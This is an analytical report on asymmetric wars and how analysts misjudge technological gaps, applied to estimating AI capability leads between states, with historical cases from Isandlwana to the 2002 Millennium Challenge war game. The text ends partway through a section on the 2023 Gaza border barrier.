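# Asymmetric conflict and misjudged technological gaps in the assessment of AI capability

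## What is a technological gap between adversaries?

A technological gap is the difference between what two adversaries' systems can do. In an asymmetric conflict, one side has far more material power than the other, including people, money, soldiers and weapons. This report calls that side the stronger one, whether or not it wins. The stronger side usually has better technology too, and its leaders tend to assume that the technology will decide the war. In some wars it has, but in others the weaker side has beaten the advanced weapons, stayed out of their reach or copied them, and the stronger side found out only after the fighting had begun. Any estimate of the gap is a guess, because the opponent has good reasons to hide or exaggerate what its systems can do.

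Governments now estimate which country has the best AI models, how far behind the others are, and whether the lead would matter in a war. An analyst can answer any one of these questions correctly and still be badly wrong about the next.

### Power, technology, skill and resolve

Scholars disagree about how lopsided a conflict must be to count as asymmetric. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) calls a state strong when its material power, defined as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, is at least ten times its adversary's. A state with a little over three times its adversary's population and a little over three times its soldiers meets this threshold. In his statistics, he halves the stronger side's figure on the grounds that large powers have commitments elsewhere, so ten to one becomes five to one. The political scientist T. V. Paul, whom he cites, sets the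 threshold at two to one.

That product does not measure technology. Two states with equal populations and equal armies get the same score even if one army has stealth aircraft and the other has rifles. Leaving out technology makes it easier to compare wars two centuries apart, but it means material power and technology need to be assessed separately.

Skill also needs to be assessed separately. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), the military analyst Stephen Biddle sorted the existing theories of victory in battle into those about numbers, technology and "force employment". Force employment is the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses what it has, such as how it takes cover, disperses, and combines infantry with artillery. Biddle gives it at least as much weight as numbers or technology. If he is right, an analyst who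 counts only equipment will overrate a well-equipped army that handles its weapons badly and underrate a poorly equipped one that fights well. Biddle does allow for cases where numbers and technology overwhelm an advantage in skill, as the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Biddle* (2006) points out in correcting one of the summaries of his book that say skill always wins.

Resolve is the willingness to keep fighting a war despite its losses and expense. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) puts resolve at the centre of what the Australian Army Research Centre describes as the earliest theory of asymmetry. Mack considers wars in which only the stronger side can invade the other's country. The people under occupation face a total war, while the occupier fights a limited one in which its survival is not at stake. The occupier's war effort must therefore compete for money and patience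 with everything else its citizens want, and this gets harder with every month without victory. So Mack distinguishes a state's "resource power" from its political capability to use that power. The weaker side wins by wearing down this political capability, even if it never destroys much of the occupier's army.

Mack also thought that analysts could infer resolve from the power ratio, because he expected the stronger side to care less as the gap widened. Arreguín-Toft doubts this, since a great power may convince itself that a distant war is vital to its standing, and its resolve may harden once its troops are committed. He puts more weight on how the two sides' strategies interact. His objection seems sound, and it means that an analyst has to estimate resolve directly rather than infer it from material power.

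### The chain from money to political result

Treverton and Jones (2005), in RAND's *Measuring National Power*, describe state power at three levels: the resources a state holds, the process by which it converts them, and the outcomes it gets. Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, had earlier divided the military part into the resources an armed force receives, its means of converting them, and its proficiency in combat. A technology race needs a slightly finer division, because a laboratory result and a weapon in the hands of troops are such different things. There are five links:

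1. **Inputs**: money, talent and, in AI, compute, which is the processing power used to train or run AI models.
2. **Technical capability**: what a side's best systems can do under test.
3. **Fielded systems**: what trained units actually have, and how many of them.
4. **Effect in battle**: what those units do to an enemy who is trying to stop them.
5. **Political result**: who gets what they went to war for.

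In AI, technical capability mostly means the performance of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Researchers compare these models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs.

A lead at one link need not carry over to the next. For example, a lead in inputs need not produce a lead in capability. More compute, better algorithms and better data do produce better models, according to the summary of the evidence in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But a rich side can waste its money, and a poor side can avoid much of the expense. It can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and run. It can also use distillation, which means putting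 many questions to a stronger model and training a cheaper one to reproduce the answers. The technique goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A side that relies on either method depends on somebody else for the next advance, but when the two sides are compared, its models may be close to the leader's at a small fraction of the cost.

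To turn a capability into working equipment, an armed force must then buy the system in quantity, train people to use it, rewrite its doctrine and arrange the supply of parts, power and data. This process, called absorption, can take far longer than the research did. A country with a mediocre model on every vehicle is ahead at this stage of a country that has the world's best model in a data centre but nothing in its brigades that can run it.

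The equipment's effectiveness depends on the enemy. Treverton and Jones call power in outcomes the most elusive of their levels because it depends on "power for what, and against whom". A system that finds vehicles easily in open desert may find few in a city, and fewer still once the enemy has learned what it detects. The last step, from battle to political result, depends on resolve. Mack argues that a side can win most of its battles and still withdraw without achieving its aims.

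Most misjudgments of a rival infer a later link in the chain from an earlier one, because an analyst can count budgets and chips and look up test scores in peacetime but can see effect in battle only in battle. According to an essay from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, conventional military doctrine makes this inference across the whole chain, assuming that superior capability and economic strength will translate into strategic success. Tellis and colleagues had reason to distrust it. Most of the usual indicators had rated two states as significant powers, but one then collapsed from within and the other proved ineffectual in war. They also noticed that a measure built on a single variable ranked countries about as well as a complicated index did, and that measures built on entirely different variables gave much the same ranking. They concluded that a ranking may tell an analyst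 little about what makes a country powerful. Agreement among several indicators is weak evidence about the later links if all of them measure the first.

### Level gap and time lag

A capability gap can be expressed as a level gap or a time lag. A level gap is the difference between two scores on the same test on the same day. A time lag is how long ago the leader first had the ability that the follower has now. If the leader scores 80 and the follower scores 70 in September, the level gap is ten points. If the leader first reached 70 in March, the time lag is six months.

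News reports describe the gap in terms of either performance or time, often without making clear which. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, while Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives an average of seven months. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they are in different units.

When the leader improves at a steady rate, converting between the units is simple:

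level gap = leader's rate of improvement × time lag

Real leaders advance unevenly. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It estimates that the open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. It also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take about seven months. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose a follower matches a model that the leader released four months ago, and the leader releases a much better one the same day. The gap in points widens at once, but the lag is still four months.

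The two measures can diverge in other ways. Scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark, so a follower on 96 may be more than a year behind a leader on 98. If both sides stop improving, the level gap stays the same but the time lag keeps growing. The time lag measures how long ago the leader first had the ability that the follower has just acquired. The follower may need much more or much less time than that to reach the leader's present position.

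The size of a measured gap depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, measured lags in hacking ability by comparing the release dates of models that performed similarly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tests of single skills as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Release dates also only approximate when the leader gained an ability, because a developer may keep a model private for some time before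 selling it. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so even an excellent score on them would be evidence of technical capability, which is still two steps away from effect in battle.

### An invented example

Aldia and Brona are two hypothetical states. Aldia spends ten times as much on military AI as Brona and has ten times the compute. It trains its own model to pick out enemy vehicles in aerial video, while Brona downloads an open-weight model and adapts it to the same task. On a benchmark of such video, Aldia's model scores 90% and Brona's 86%. The capability gap between them is small despite the enormous gap in inputs.

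Aldia puts its model on 40 expensive aircraft that can each make five strikes a day, or 200 in total. Brona puts its model on cheap drones and sends 200 of them a day. When the war starts, Brona sets out nine inflatable decoys for every real vehicle. The benchmark contained no decoys, and Aldia's model cannot tell them from real vehicles, so only one strike in ten, or 20 a day, destroys a vehicle. Aldia shoots down three in every four drones, and the remaining 50 each destroy a vehicle. Brona therefore destroys 50 vehicles a day to Aldia's 20, even though its model is worse and its budget is a tenth of Aldia's.

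Brona could still lose, though. If it began with 1,000 vehicles and Aldia with 5,000, then at these rates Brona would run out on day 50 and Aldia on day 100, so Aldia would win if both sides fought to the end. Brona hopes that Aldia's government will decide before day 50, with up to 2,500 vehicles lost, that the war is not worth it. The budgets and benchmark scores do not indicate whether it will.

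### Two directions of error

The same bad inference can lead one side to underestimate its rival and the other to overestimate it. If Aldia's planners judge Brona's army by Brona's budget, they will rate it far too low. Brona's planners, looking at the same two budgets, may rate Aldia's aircraft far too high and back down in a dispute when they could have held their position. A ministry might also make both errors about the same rival, overrating its laboratories and underrating its soldiers.

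Underestimating an adversary's technology leads to surprise and, at worst, defeat. A government starts a war it would otherwise have avoided, or sends its forces into one without defences against weapons it thought the enemy lacked. Overestimating an adversary's technology wastes money and engineers' time on countering systems that do not exist or do not work. It can also start an arms race, because the rival sees the build-up, cannot be sure that it is defensive, and builds in turn. The gap that the first side feared may then become real, partly because of its own build-up.

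Many planners think being surprised by a strong rival is worse than over-preparing, so they lean towards caution. This is partly justified. If each unit of under-preparation does nine times as much harm as a unit of over-preparation, the policy that does the least harm on average is to prepare for a rival so strong that there is only a one in ten chance of meeting a stronger one. But that calculation assumes the rival's strength is fixed, and in an arms race it changes. The calculation also only justifies preparing more, not raising the estimate of the rival's strength. If an analyst adds a safety margin without saying so and a planner then adds another, the government has no unbiased estimate to work from.

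Overestimating a rival also leaves less evidence than underestimating one. A war publicly exposes underestimation, but a state that overestimates its rival tends to avoid the war that would correct its mistake, so the mistake can last for decades.

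## How often does the stronger side lose?

The stronger side has won about seven in ten of the asymmetric wars since 1800, but only about half of those since 1950. Both figures come from Arreguín-Toft, who turned his 2001 article into a book in 2005. "Stronger" here means having far more people and soldiers, so the figures do not measure how often the side with better weapons loses.

### Delay and domestic politics

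Mack traces the stronger side's defeat to unequal stakes, since the weaker side fights for survival and the stronger side does not. The insurgents cannot invade their enemy's country, so its government can always replace the soldiers they kill. They can win only if that government becomes unwilling to do so. Until then, they have to survive by refusing the open battles in which European armies had destroyed their colonial opponents, and they have to keep inflicting losses. Mack calls dead soldiers and wrecked equipment direct costs, and thinks they matter only when they produce indirect costs at home, such as higher taxes, conscription, and disagreement about what the war is for. These costs rise as the war goes on.

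The stronger side's generals meanwhile face a dilemma that Mack takes from Mao Zedong and the Vietnamese commander Vo Nguyen Giap. If they spread their troops out to hold territory, guerrillas can attack the small garrisons. If they concentrate them, they leave the rest of the country unguarded. Sending more troops would help, but it increases opposition at home, and withdrawing some to calm that opposition weakens the garrisons again. Eventually the factions that want to leave outweigh those that want to stay. Mack thinks the leaders concede because they have no choice, not because they change their minds about the war.

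France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and was losing. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu that year involved only 3% of its forces there, so it changed the military balance little, but it left the government unable to raise more troops and carry on. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' network in Algiers in 1957, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still gave up the country a few years later, partly because its army's use of torture had turned many people in France against the war.

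Mack's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. The insurgents won most of the wars he discusses, and he conceded that there were too few to test statistically. He also had to explain why the Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He argued that Moscow saw its own security at stake, and that the resistance collapsed before delay could have any effect. That is reasonable, but it requires him to concede that a great power may care a lot about a war with a much weaker country.

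Mack argued that delay can defeat dictatorships as well as democracies, because closed regimes have the same quarrels over money and men, but inside their elites. Portugal was a harder case because its dictatorship was still fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau when he wrote. Before the article appeared, however, a coup overthrew the Portuguese government, and Mack added a note that the new one no longer insisted on keeping the colonies. Later work also gives little support to the idea that democracies are especially bad at these wars. Zhukov, a researcher at the US National Defense University, examined almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies were more likely to succeed, although the importance of regime type depended on how strictly he defined success.

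Larisa Deriglazova tested an account like Mack's on two conflict databases in her 2014 book on asymmetric conflict since 1945 and found support for it, according to the review *Great Powers, Small Wars* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The reviewer was less convinced by her case studies, which compare a declining Britain's many colonial wars with a single American war in Iraq.

### Direct and indirect strategies

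Mack's argument does not explain why some of these wars drag on while others end in weeks. Arreguín-Toft thinks it depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. He studied 197 wars between 1800 and 1998, mostly from the Correlates of War project, a standard catalogue of wars. Each war averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by its number of soldiers, and included only wars in which the stronger side's figure, after being halved, was still at least five times the weaker side's.

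He then sorted strategies into direct and indirect. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces: the attacker tries to destroy them or seize territory, and the defender tries to prevent this. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to fight. For the weaker side that means guerrilla war, in which it inflicts losses while avoiding pitched battles. For the stronger side it means what he calls barbarism, mainly the systematic targeting of civilians. If both sides choose the same type of strategy, the stronger side keeps its advantage and should win quickly. If they choose different types, the war should drag on, leaving time for the domestic political pressure Mack described to build.

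The results were broadly what he expected. The stronger side won 76% of the same-approach wars, and the weaker side won 63% of the opposite-approach wars. Opposite-approach wars lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 years for same-approach wars.

Vietnam shows how he applies the scheme. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Multiplying each pair and halving the American product gives a ratio of about 50 to one. Arreguín-Toft then divides the war into four contests that overlapped in time:

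- The American bombing of North Vietnam was an indirect attack, and the North met it with a direct defence of fighter aircraft and missiles. The United States lost.
- In the battles between regular units, both sides were direct. North Vietnam lost.
- American search-and-destroy operations were a direct attack on guerrillas, whose strategy was indirect. The United States lost.
- The Phoenix programme, which killed leaders of the insurgency, and the forced resettlement of villagers were indirect attacks on the same guerrillas. North Vietnam lost.

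All four results match the theory. He judged that the direct attack on guerrillas decided the war, which makes Vietnam an opposite-approach war that the stronger side lost, as predicted. His appendix, however, lists Vietnam as a same-approach war, which the theory wrongly predicts the stronger side would win.

Some of his rules also let the outcome influence the coding. Bombing that kills civilians counts as indirect if the attacker continues after its own damage assessments have cast doubt on whether the bombing works, so failing campaigns are more likely than successful ones to count as indirect. In 29 wars the strategies changed, and he used the last pairing. A stronger side that kept changing its approach until something worked is therefore recorded with the approach that worked.

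The theory also covers fewer than a third of the upsets. A count of the appendix gives 22 opposite-approach wars, of which the weaker side won 14, and about 35 same-approach wars that the stronger side failed to win, including French Indochina, Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Still, a mismatch of strategies does seem to worsen the stronger side's odds.

The decline in the stronger side's win rate since 1800 is the best-known result. The first three columns of figures below come from the 2005 book. The last comes from the 2001 article, which covers slightly fewer wars because Arreguín-Toft could not identify the strategies used in some.

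| Period | Wars | Stronger side won | Stronger side did not win | Share of wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the trend to imitation. After the Second World War the great powers copied one another's mechanised armies, which they had designed for a war in Europe, while insurgents from Algeria to Malaya copied Mao. Opposite-approach wars became about four times as common, and so did the stronger side's failures. But if the stronger side wins 76% of same-approach wars and 37% of opposite-approach wars, this shift should have lowered its overall win rate by only about six percentage points. The rate fell by 39 points, so most of the decline must have another cause.

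### Skill and machines

Delay cannot explain every upset either. Arreguín-Toft's list includes the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, which lasted only six days, as a failure by the stronger side, presumably because the Arab states had far more people and soldiers. A difference in skill is a much better explanation, and Biddle's theory of force employment is useful here.

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argues that in conventional battles since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that troops survive only if they spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while others keep the enemy under fire. Defenders also need positions several kilometres deep, with reserves behind them. An army that has mastered these methods can fight a better-armed enemy without ruinous losses, while one that hasn't suffers terrible losses that grow with each improvement in weapons.

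He tests this on three offensives. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines with few tanks, mainly by using new infantry tactics. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but could not break through a deep defence. In 1991 Iraqi forces put their tanks in poorly prepared positions, and American crews with better sights and guns destroyed them with very few losses. If Biddle is right, the effect of a given gap in technology depends heavily on how well the side with worse equipment hides and moves. Three offensives are a small sample, though, and the theory explains who takes ground rather than who achieves their war aims.

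In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) argue that better equipment can be a handicap in a guerrilla war. They collected data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which the rebels fought as guerrillas, at least 1,000 people died in battle, and each side suffered at least 100 casualties. Great powers defeated the insurgents in nearly 81% of cases before the First World War and 40% after it. Other states did so in 80% and 33% of cases, respectively.

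Their explanation is that mechanised armies know less about the local population. Nineteenth-century armies took or bought most of their food and other supplies from the people around them. This was often brutal, but soldiers who dealt with villagers constantly learned the local languages and feuds and found out who was helping the rebels, so they could reward and punish the right people. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from elsewhere and needs a large share of its soldiers to run and maintain the machines. It has less contact with the population and learns less from it, so it hurts more people who had nothing to do with the insurgency, and some of them then join the insurgents.

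To test this, Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation as the number of soldiers per vehicle. They report that states were more likely to lose if their forces were more mechanised, if they were occupiers, or if their opponents had foreign support. Rough terrain did not appear to matter, though many people assume it helps guerrillas. They also compared how well two US Army divisions with different levels of mechanisation gathered intelligence in northern Iraq in 2003–04.

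The change after the First World War would prove little by itself, since nationalism and modern small arms spread in the same century. Lyall and Wilson also tested their argument within each era, which makes it more convincing. The record of the smaller states fits their argument less well, because their success rate fell at least as far as the great powers' even though many of them must have had far fewer vehicles. Mechanisation probably made things worse for armies that were already finding insurgents harder to beat for other reasons.

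### Which wars, and what counts as winning

These percentages cover only disputes that became wars. A government that expects to lose badly will often give in to a threat, and catalogues of wars leave out successes of that kind. They also leave out quick successes with few deaths, which is why Czechoslovakia in 1968 is missing from Arreguín-Toft's list. The weaker sides that do fight probably have some reason to think they can hold out. A 50% win rate in wars since 1950 therefore does not mean that a great power has only an even chance of getting its way in a dispute with a much weaker country.

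Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies before 1900 but are sure they missed some, because a state that wiped out a rebel group and its society may have left no one to record the war. Including those wars would raise the stronger side's early win rate and make the later decline look steeper.

The definition of victory also makes a large difference. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so the 51.2% in the table includes the Korean War. Lyall and Wilson code draws separately but count them as losses when they chart the trend. One of their draws is Djibouti's war of 1991–94, in which the rebels disarmed in exchange for two cabinet posts. Most governments would probably call that a success, because the government stayed in power and the insurgency ended.

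Results also depend on when the count stops. The overall figure of 71.5% in Arreguín-Toft's book covers 200 wars, made up of the 198 in the table plus Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. The percentages in the table work out at 141 wins, and 71.5% of 200 is 143, so both American wars must have been counted as victories. The book's publisher describes Afghanistan as a war the United States won "in a few months", but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

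The decline still seems real, because it appears in two datasets that use different definitions and different sets of wars. In both, the stronger side or the government won about four times in five in the second half of the nineteenth century or up to the First World War, and half the time or less in recent decades. The datasets share some sources, so they are not fully independent. An exact figure such as 48.8% is much less reliable than the overall trend, because it represents 21 wars out of 43, and judging two or three of them differently would change it by several points.

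Stronger sides still win often, despite the decline. Arreguín-Toft's list of their victories since the Second World War includes Britain's campaigns in Malaya and Kenya, China's war with India in 1962, and Peru's civil war of 1982–92. Several of these were wars against guerrillas. Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015) argue that scholars of civil war rely too heavily on political programmes and civilian loyalties to explain outcomes, and that military capability helps determine which rebels win.

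### Where technology decided the war

Arreguín-Toft's list of wars suggests that leaving technology out of his power ratio affects his results more than he thinks. He treats technology as something that multiplies or divides a state's power, but considers the effect of omitting it marginal. The list includes the Second Opium War of 1856–60 and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 as failures by the stronger side. He does not name that side, but on population multiplied by soldiers it was almost certainly China. Britain and France had better guns and ships than China in the Opium War, and Japan had more modern forces in 1894, so the side with the better technology won both wars. At least two wars on the list are therefore evidence against the claim that advanced armies often lose to primitive ones.

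The colonial wars are the clearest cases of technology deciding the outcome, though the losing side's tactics contributed. Mack quotes Mao's remark that local forces with inferior weapons always lose when they fight a modern army on its own terms, as they did against the British in Sudan and the Italians in Ethiopia. Italy lost to Ethiopia in 1896 but conquered it in 1936 with aircraft and poison gas that the Ethiopians could not counter. It also sent a far larger army the second time, so technology was only part of the reason it won.

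Russia's war against the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus, began in 1830 and took much longer. The mountain strongholds could not have protected their defenders from Russia's heavy artillery, but to reach them the army had to cross the beech forests of Chechnya, where fighters ambushed its columns and disappeared. The Russians eventually cut down much of the forest. By 1859 they could bring the guns within range, and the resistance soon collapsed. Russia had held its technological advantage for most of three decades, but it won only after an enormous effort to create conditions in which it could use the guns.

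The United States and its allies already had such conditions in 1991. Iraq's army stood in open desert, and the coalition aimed only to remove it from Kuwait, which took about six weeks. Destroying enemy equipment achieved that aim, but it would have done much less for a coalition that wanted to govern Iraq. *How the Strong Lose Wars*, an article on the asymmetric wars of 1990–2008, centers on this distinction between transformative war aims and others. An analyst estimating the value of a technological lead would need to know how its holder intends to use it, which the power ratios and the number of vehicles don't show.

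## Why do advanced armed forces underestimate weaker opponents?

In each of the five cases below, a well-equipped force underestimated its opponent despite some evidence to the contrary before the fighting started. A stronger side can also lose a war when it understands its enemy, because it cares less about the outcome or wants something that weapons cannot achieve. One of the five cases is a war game, which makes it easier to see how the losing side responded to an unwelcome result.

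### Isandlwana, 1879

Britain invaded the Zulu Kingdom in January 1879 with an army under Lord Chelmsford. His infantry carried the Martini-Henry, a modern breech-loading rifle, and he had field guns and rockets. Most Zulu soldiers had spears and cowhide shields, and the few with firearms had old ones and shot badly. Small European forces had beaten much larger African armies in the open many times, so experience supported Chelmsford's belief that firepower would stop a Zulu charge. He worried instead that the Zulus would refuse to fight, slip past him and raid the British colony of Natal.

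Chelmsford pitched camp below the hill of Isandlwana on 20 January. Standing orders required him to entrench, but he did not. He also did not draw the wagons into a defensive ring, because he thought it would take a week. At dawn on the 22nd he took about 2,800 men away to look for the Zulu army, which was hiding a few miles from the camp. The Zulus had marched 80 km in five days, while his column had managed about 16 km in ten. Scouts reported some 4,000 Zulus nearby at seven that morning, and a message reached Chelmsford between nine and ten, but he did not turn back. At around eleven a patrol stumbled on the main army of about 20,000. The officer in charge of the camp spread his riflemen out in a long line to meet the attack, and the Zulus went round the ends. They killed more than 1,300 of roughly 1,800 defenders and lost between 1,000 and 3,000 men.

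That afternoon and night, about 150 soldiers at the nearby mission station of Rorke's Drift held off 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus and lost 17 men. They had the same rifles as the men at Isandlwana and were more heavily outnumbered, but they had built barricades from grain sacks and biscuit boxes. In July, Chelmsford advanced on the Zulu capital, Ulundi, with about 5,200 men, whom he kept in a closed square. They beat 12,000 to 15,000 Zulus and lost no more than 18 men. Rorke's Drift is the better comparison with Isandlwana, because at Ulundi the British had more guns and were less outnumbered. Chelmsford was right about the rifles, but he wrongly assumed that they would be just as deadly when the soldiers stood far apart in the open.

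### Adwa, 1896

Italy claimed that a treaty had made Ethiopia its protectorate, and Emperor Menelik II rejected the claim. In January 1895 an Italian colonial force of fewer than 4,000 beat about 19,000 men from the northern province of Tigray at Coatit, killing 1,500 and losing 95. More than a third of the Tigrayans had only swords and spears, and the rest soon ran short of ammunition. An Italian judging by Coatit alone would have concluded that one colonial soldier could match about five Ethiopians.

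Menelik's own army was much better armed, because he had spent years buying modern rifles, ammunition and artillery from Europeans. Italy itself had supplied some of these when it hoped to use him, so the Italians knew he was buying arms. They also expected his rivals to desert him, but Mengesha, the Tigrayan prince they had beaten at Coatit, fought on his side. In December 1895 an Ethiopian force attacked an Italian detachment of 2,350 at Amba Alagi and killed 1,539 of them, losing 276 men.

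By February 1896, the Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, had good reason to be careful. At first he stayed in a strong position and considered retreating. But his food was running out, the prime minister in Rome was demanding a victory, and his brigade commanders opposed a withdrawal. He advanced on the night of 29 February. His brigades lost contact with one another in poorly mapped mountains, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately the next day. Of his force of at most 17,770 men, about 6,000 died and 3,865 were captured. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year.

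The Ethiopians outnumbered the Italians by between four and seven to one at Adwa. The odds at Coatit had been about five to one, so numbers alone cannot explain why Italy won there and lost at Adwa. Part of the explanation is that the Italian brigades were scattered at Adwa, and Menelik's rifles and artillery explain much of the rest. Italy was roughly right to think little of Tigray's forces in 1895, but it badly underestimated the imperial army a year later. A weaker side that can buy weapons abroad may close a gap faster than its opponent revises its estimate.

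### Malaya and the Zero, 1941

Britain had no fleet to spare for the defence of Malaya and the naval base at Singapore, so it planned to rely on aircraft. The chiefs of staff wanted 336 modern ones there by the end of 1941. When Japan attacked on 8 December, there were 158, most of them out of date, according to Maltby's *Report on the Operations of the Royal Air Force*. Maltby, who commanded the air force there in the last days before Singapore fell, wrote that its squadrons had trained to meet a "third-rate" enemy. The tactics its fighter pilots had learned led to heavy losses against the Zero, the Japanese navy's new fighter.

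A detailed description of the Zero, written in Chinese, reached Singapore in about July 1941, and a flight lieutenant at one of the airfields translated it. Air headquarters had no intelligence section of its own, so the translation should have gone to the intelligence bureau that served all three services. Maltby could not establish whether it did, but he was certain that air headquarters never examined it.

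Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the commander-in-chief in the Far East, included figures comparing the two sides' fighters in his despatch (The London Gazette, 1948). The figures for the Buffalo, the main British fighter in Malaya, came from a British test report of July 1941, and those for the Zero came from official intelligence.

| Fighter | Minutes needed to reach 13,000 feet | Mph at 10,000 feet | Mph at 20,000 feet |
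|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.3 | 315 | 295 |
| Buffalo | 6.1 | about 270 | 292 |

The Buffalo never reached 292 mph in Malaya. Brooke-Popham did not date the comparison, so his staff may have drawn it up only after the defeat. But British commanders already knew of the Zero. In an October 1941 interview reproduced in Airminded's *Score Zero*, Air Vice-Marshal Pulford, Maltby's predecessor, told The Times that the Zero was one of Japan's best fighters and that the Buffaloes would have "no difficulty" with it.

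Pulford's remark is weaker evidence of what he believed than it seems. Brooke-Popham explained in The London Gazette that British commanders publicized Malaya's growing strength in the hope of deterring Japan, and that he had asked reporters he trusted not to print that he was short of aircraft. The training is better evidence, because commanders would not have taught pilots the wrong tactics just to deter Japan.

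The same low opinion was common in London. Kotani (2002), in *The Image of British Intelligence Service toward Japan, 1937-1941*, found that several reports had stressed the strengths of Japanese forces but officers rejected them as "unrealistic". Staff officers also called warnings from the intelligence bureau in the Far East alarmist or defeatist. Kotani blames racial prejudice, a shortage of specialists on the region, and the difficulty of fighting in Europe and Asia at once. This last problem gave officers a motive to disbelieve the reports, because if the Japanese air force was good, Malaya needed modern fighters that Britain was already using elsewhere.

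Prejudice explains only part of this underestimation. Pyke (2017) found that American assessments of Japanese military aviation from the 1920s contained much criticism of Japanese personnel, but most contained no claim of racial inferiority. Some of the criticism was accurate, but even a fair report from the 1920s could mislead a reader in 1941 if nobody had checked it since.

Britain also misjudged Japan's timing. At the end of September 1941, senior British officials and commanders met in Singapore and agreed that Japan must want to avoid a war in the south for the next few months. Japan attacked ten weeks later. In the first five days, the number of serviceable British aircraft in Malaya fell from 158 to 108, and reconnaissance aircraft from 24 to seven. Japanese aircraft sank the battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse on 10 December, and Singapore surrendered on 15 February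 1942.

It is hard to know how much a better estimate would have helped. A history of the Indian Ocean's defence, reposted by Weapons and Warfare, argues that British forecasts of the forces Japan would send against Malaya were consistently good. Maltby, however, wrote that both the number and the quality of Japanese aircraft were a surprise. Either way, better intelligence could have changed how the pilots trained, which would have taken very few resources, but it could not have supplied the missing 178 aircraft.

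### The Millennium Challenge war game, 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops. It was meant to test a new way of fighting, in which linked sensors and fast communications would let American commanders see more than the enemy and act sooner. Blue was the American side, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded Red, an unnamed state on the Persian Gulf.

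Blue destroyed Red's main communication links, expecting Van Riper to switch to radios and telephones that it could intercept. Instead, he sent orders by motorcycle and signalled to aircraft with lights. When Blue issued an ultimatum and moved its fleet into the Gulf, he attacked first. He fired more cruise missiles than the ships' defences could handle, then sent swarms of small boats, some on suicide missions. By the usual count, Blue lost 16 warships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, about 20,000 people might have died.

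The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They then required Red to switch on air-defence radars where Blue could find and destroy them, and barred it from firing on the aircraft that brought Blue's troops ashore. Van Riper found that his units were getting orders that contradicted his own. He stopped commanding Red partway through and later complained publicly that the organisers had scripted Blue's victory.

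The organisers' defence of the restart was reasonable. Thousands of real soldiers, sailors and airmen had gathered to practise particular operations on a fixed schedule, and stopping when the fleet sank at the beginning would have left them idle for two weeks. Defenders of the exercise also argued that the simulation had put the ships closer to the coast than a real admiral would have, and had represented the ships' defences poorly. If so, the sinking was partly due to the software. A single run is also weak evidence about what would happen in a real war.

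The restrictions on Red would have been fine in a rehearsal, but they are harder to defend because officials also presented the exercise as a test that had validated the new concepts. Blue's later success could not show that the concepts worked against an enemy who was free to hide his radars and shoot at the landing force. The command that ran the exercise conceded in its final report that it had restricted Red so heavily that the outcome was scripted. The first attack may have been the most informative part of the exercise, if only because nobody on Blue's side had planned for it.

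### The Gaza border, 7 October 2023

In December 2021, less than two years before the Hamas attack, Israel announced that it had finished a $1.1 billion barrier along its 40-mile border with Gaza. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* describes the barrier's radar, cameras, underground sensors and remote-controlled weapons. According to All Israel News, the army's investigation found that the designers had meant the barrier to contain occasional border riots, not to stop a large invasion. But it made commanders feel safe enough to reduce the number of troops behind it, especially at weekends.

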